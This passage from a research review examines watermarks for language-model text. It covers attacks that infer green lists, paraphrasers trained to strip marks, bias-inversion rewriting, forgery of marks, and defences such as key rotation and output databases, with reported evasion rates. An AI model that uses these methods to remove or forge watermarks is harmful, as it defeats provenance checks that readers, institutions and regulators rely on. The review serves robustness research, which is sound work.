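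They then steered DIPPER away from the tokens they believed were green, as Rastogi and Pruthi did, but on texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens. The table shows how many texts evaded a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% while scoring at least 0.7 on P-SP. The ranges cover two watermarked models and two sets of prompts.

| Scheme | Context width | Plain DIPPER | DIPPER with inferred lists |
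|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram-Watermark | 0 | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Original scheme | 1 | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 3 | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum of three hashes | 3 | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The Unigram-Watermark row supports Rastogi and Pruthi's main finding with different models, longer texts, and a reference drawn from another language model's output instead of human writing. The SelfHash row contradicts the claim that long texts stay detectable. Other ways of rewriting the SelfHash texts were far less effective. ChatGPT hid 16–20% of them from the detector, and five rounds of DIPPER hid 12–32%. The detector's threshold was stricter than the usual 1%, which favours the attacker. But the median attacked text in all four SelfHash tests had a p-value of 0.03 or more, so at least half would have escaped detection at 1% too.

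The last row shows that a wider context makes the watermark more vulnerable to paraphrasing. When all three preceding tokens affect the list, ordinary paraphrasing already removes the watermark from most texts.

An attacker who knows which tokens are green can also favour them to forge the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues used Mistral-7B to write forgeries of SelfHash that were of good quality and passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time. This worked for harmful text too, although they had learned the lists from harmless replies. A positive detector result is therefore weak evidence that the operator's model wrote the text.

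### Attacks that learn no list

Inferring a green list requires text from the provider's model, and the list is useless against a different key. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, instead trained paraphrasers to remove watermarks whatever the key. Their attacker knows how a type of watermark works but has none of the provider's text. They generated watermarked practice texts with an open model and their own keys, so they could check which paraphrases had lost the watermark and train the paraphrasers to prefer those.

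Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. The paraphrasers evaded the watermark they were trained against at least 96.6% of the time at a 1% threshold, and other watermarks at least 94.3% of the time. On one of the four watermarks, Llama-2-7B without this training succeeded 61.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 succeeded 86.1% of the time.

The trained paraphrasers reused fewer phrases from the original, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues had relied on such reuse to keep long texts detectable. In a test of the green-list scheme, Diaa and colleagues found that texts of about 500 tokens had a median p-value of 0.10 after ordinary paraphrasing and 0.4 after the trained kind. If longer texts kept the same proportion of surplus green tokens, the detector would need roughly 1,650 tokens to catch half of the ordinary paraphrases at the 1% threshold, and about 42,000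 to catch half of the trained ones.

Hwang, Park and Ok (2026), in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, describe an attack that needs no training, queries or knowledge of the scheme. Most of the words that a watermarked model chooses freely are green, so its text reveals part of the green list. They used an ordinary language model to find the more surprising words in the text, and made a rewriting model less likely to use them. The attack evaded seven watermarks between 98% and 100% of the time with each of three rewriting models. Plain rewriting by GPT-4o-mini succeeded 49.6% of the time on average.

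These rates depend on the detectors' default thresholds, which are strict. The default for Unigram-Watermark is z = 4. After plain rewriting by Llama-3.1-8B, texts had an average z-score of 3.04, with a standard deviation of 1.52. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector catches about 26% of those texts at the default threshold but 68% at z = 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. After the attack by Hwang and colleagues, the average was −0.34, and the detector would catch only about 5% even at the lower threshold. The attack's advantage over plain rewriting is therefore larger than it appears at the default thresholds.

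The attack alters the text somewhat. GPT-4o rated how well rewrites of SIR texts kept the original meaning, and the scores were 4.76 out of 5 for plain rewriting and 4.24 with the penalty on surprising words. A score of 4 allows small differences of nuance but no factual changes.

### How much does the list still add?

If an ordinary rewrite removes the watermark, an attacker has little reason to infer the green list. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, paraphrase 200-token texts once. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of their own watermark fell from 92% to 32%, and detection of a version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme fell from 83% to 25%. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the rates were 17% and 12%. However, the researchers had trained these watermarks into the weights of open models, so that the signal would remain when users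 ran the models themselves. Models learn such signals imperfectly, and a watermark that the operator adds during generation usually starts out stronger.

A more capable model isn't always better at removing watermarks, either. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, plain rewriting by Llama-3.1-8B hid 73% of Unigram-Watermark texts from the detector at its default threshold, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30% for GPT-4o-mini. The stronger models may have kept more of the original wording, since nothing pushed them to change it.

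Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, measured the benefit of inferred rules more directly. They collected 10,000 outputs for each of three watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID, which changes token sampling but not the logits. On 200-token texts, at a 1% false-positive rate, the detectors caught 3–27% after plain DIPPER and 0–4% when DIPPER also used the inferred rules. Plain DIPPER had already made most texts undetectable, so the rules could not add much.

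The inferred rules still removed a signal that longer texts would have exposed. After plain DIPPER, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.80, so watermarked texts still tended to score higher than human ones. With the inferred rules, it was between 0.37 and 0.55, close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their way of applying the rules damages text quality by a relatively large amount.

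Inferred lists therefore matter most for long texts, as the SelfHash results also show. But an attacker may be able to get much of the same benefit from the text itself. Hwang and colleagues tested SIR on 600-token texts. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 57.7% of them after plain rewriting by Llama-3.1-8B, 41.2% after DIPPER at L60, and 4.0% after Hwang and colleagues' own attack.

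Forgery differs from removal because a forger must know which tokens to favour, and a single watermarked text reveals only a few of them. It is also harder. At a 1% false-positive rate, Zhang and colleagues' forgeries passed as watermarked in 36–48% of attempts on Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, but in only 4–13% on SynthID. When the green list depended on the four preceding tokens, their forgeries were only slightly easier to mistake for watermarked text than ordinary writing was (AUC 0.61).

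### Slow erasure by random edits

The most general argument against watermarks is a theorem from *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024). In its attack, an attacker makes random edits to a text and keeps those that preserve its quality. After enough edits, the text is effectively a random draw from all the good answers to the same prompt, so it no longer carries a watermark. The proof assumes that the edits soon make the text independent of its starting point and that the attacker can judge quality reliably.

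Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, found that neither assumption held in practice. They applied seven kinds of edit, from swapping single words to rewriting whole documents, for up to 1,000 steps. They then gave language models an edited text and two possible originals, both written for the same prompt. The models identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, although the first model failed in 53 of them and stronger models were needed for those. The best automatic judge of quality reached an F1 of only 77.4% against human judgments.

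Attacks of this kind removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average across the original scheme, SIR and Adaptive Text Watermark. The rate fell to 10.5% when the text also had to pass a human check of its quality.

The test with two originals counts against the theorem's assumption, but it is little help in judging whether a watermark is safe. Someone who wants to pass off an essay as their own doesn't need to make it independent of the original. A good paraphrase should be easy to match to its source, and Rastogi and Pruthi removed watermarks while keeping most of the meaning. Their attacker also pushes every word choice away from the green list, while random edits reduce the surplus of green tokens only by chance.

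The human check casts more doubt on the attacks described above, because people rejected about 60% of the apparent successes that the automatic judge had accepted. Rastogi and Pruthi, Jovanović and colleagues, Diaa and colleagues, and Hwang and colleagues all relied on automatic scores. Their evasion rates are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, though human reviewers might reject fewer of their texts because a single fluent paraphrase probably loses less quality than hundreds of random edits.

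### Watermarks on whole sentences

Despite SIR's out-of-domain failure, some newer schemes still tie watermarks to meaning, and they do so by marking whole sentences. SimMark rewrites each sentence until the similarity between its embedding and that of the previous sentence falls within a chosen range. The detector counts the neighbouring pairs whose similarity is in that range.

This signal survived DIPPER in tests by Hwang and colleagues, where only 5% of SimMark texts escaped detection at L60, or 8% with reordering, at an FPR of 1%. But 54% escaped after plain rewriting by Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% after the team's own attack. They attribute the difference to sentence boundaries, which DIPPER leaves in place. A model that rewrites the whole document can merge or split sentences, which changes the pairs that the detector compares. A good result against DIPPER therefore does not show that a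 watermark survives paraphrasing in general.

Hwang and colleagues also attacked PMark, a more recent sentence-level scheme. Afterwards, the detector caught only 4% of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and the average score for preserving meaning was 4.35 out of 5. Their attack did not try to infer which similarities the schemes favour. They suggest that an attacker could use their own embedding model to estimate the favoured range, but leave that to future work. Sentence-level watermarks thus remain largely untested against the kind of attacker that Rastogi and Pruthi studied, although an attacker who knows less can already remove much of their signal.

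### Changing the list or keeping the outputs

Zhao and colleagues had suggested that an operator could refresh the fixed green list from time to time. But the detector must then try every list that might have been in use, and each extra list adds another chance of a false alarm. In the earlier example of a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, the threshold for an overall FPR of 1% is 117 green tokens with one list, about 123 with twelve monthly lists and about 129 with a year of daily lists. The detector would still catch a text with 140 green tokens, but it might miss one that had lost some to paraphrasing.

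Changing the green list would help little unless it happened very often. Rastogi and Pruthi needed about 780 continuations to estimate a list, which would cost about a dollar at the prices that Jovanović and colleagues assumed. An attacker could collect that many in a day and start again whenever the list changed. A new list also would not stop the paraphrasers that Diaa and colleagues trained, because those paraphrasers do not depend on a particular key.

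Jovanović and colleagues tested a server that picked one of four keys at random for each reply, and could still forge SelfHash 68–73% of the time. They also cite a finding by Pang and colleagues that switching among more than a few keys makes the watermark easier to remove. The differences between the keys' green lists average out over many replies, which reveals how the model would write without a watermark.

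Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that does not depend on a secret list. The provider stores everything its model writes, and the detector searches the stored texts for one with a similar meaning, so a paraphrase that preserves the meaning can still be detected. With a database of 15 million outputs, they detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at 1% FPR. The results of Harel-Canada and colleagues give the idea some support, since their models could still match texts to their originals after hundreds of edits, although each match was between only two candidates rather than millions.

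This method requires the provider to keep a searchable record of its users' private conversations, and chance matches become more likely as the record grows. Only the provider can run the search or let others run it. The method also doesn't help with open models, which people can run on their own computers without sending the output to anyone.

### Present use and EU rules

Google is the clearest example of a provider that watermarks text. Its researchers described SynthID's text watermark in *Nature* in 2024, after a trial on almost 20 million responses from its chatbot, Gemini. In 2025, Diaa and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind and Meta had deployed watermarks experimentally. The Meta system they cited marks synthetic speech. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to make the output machine-readably marked and detectable as artificial. The marking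 must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not specify which attacks a mark must survive.
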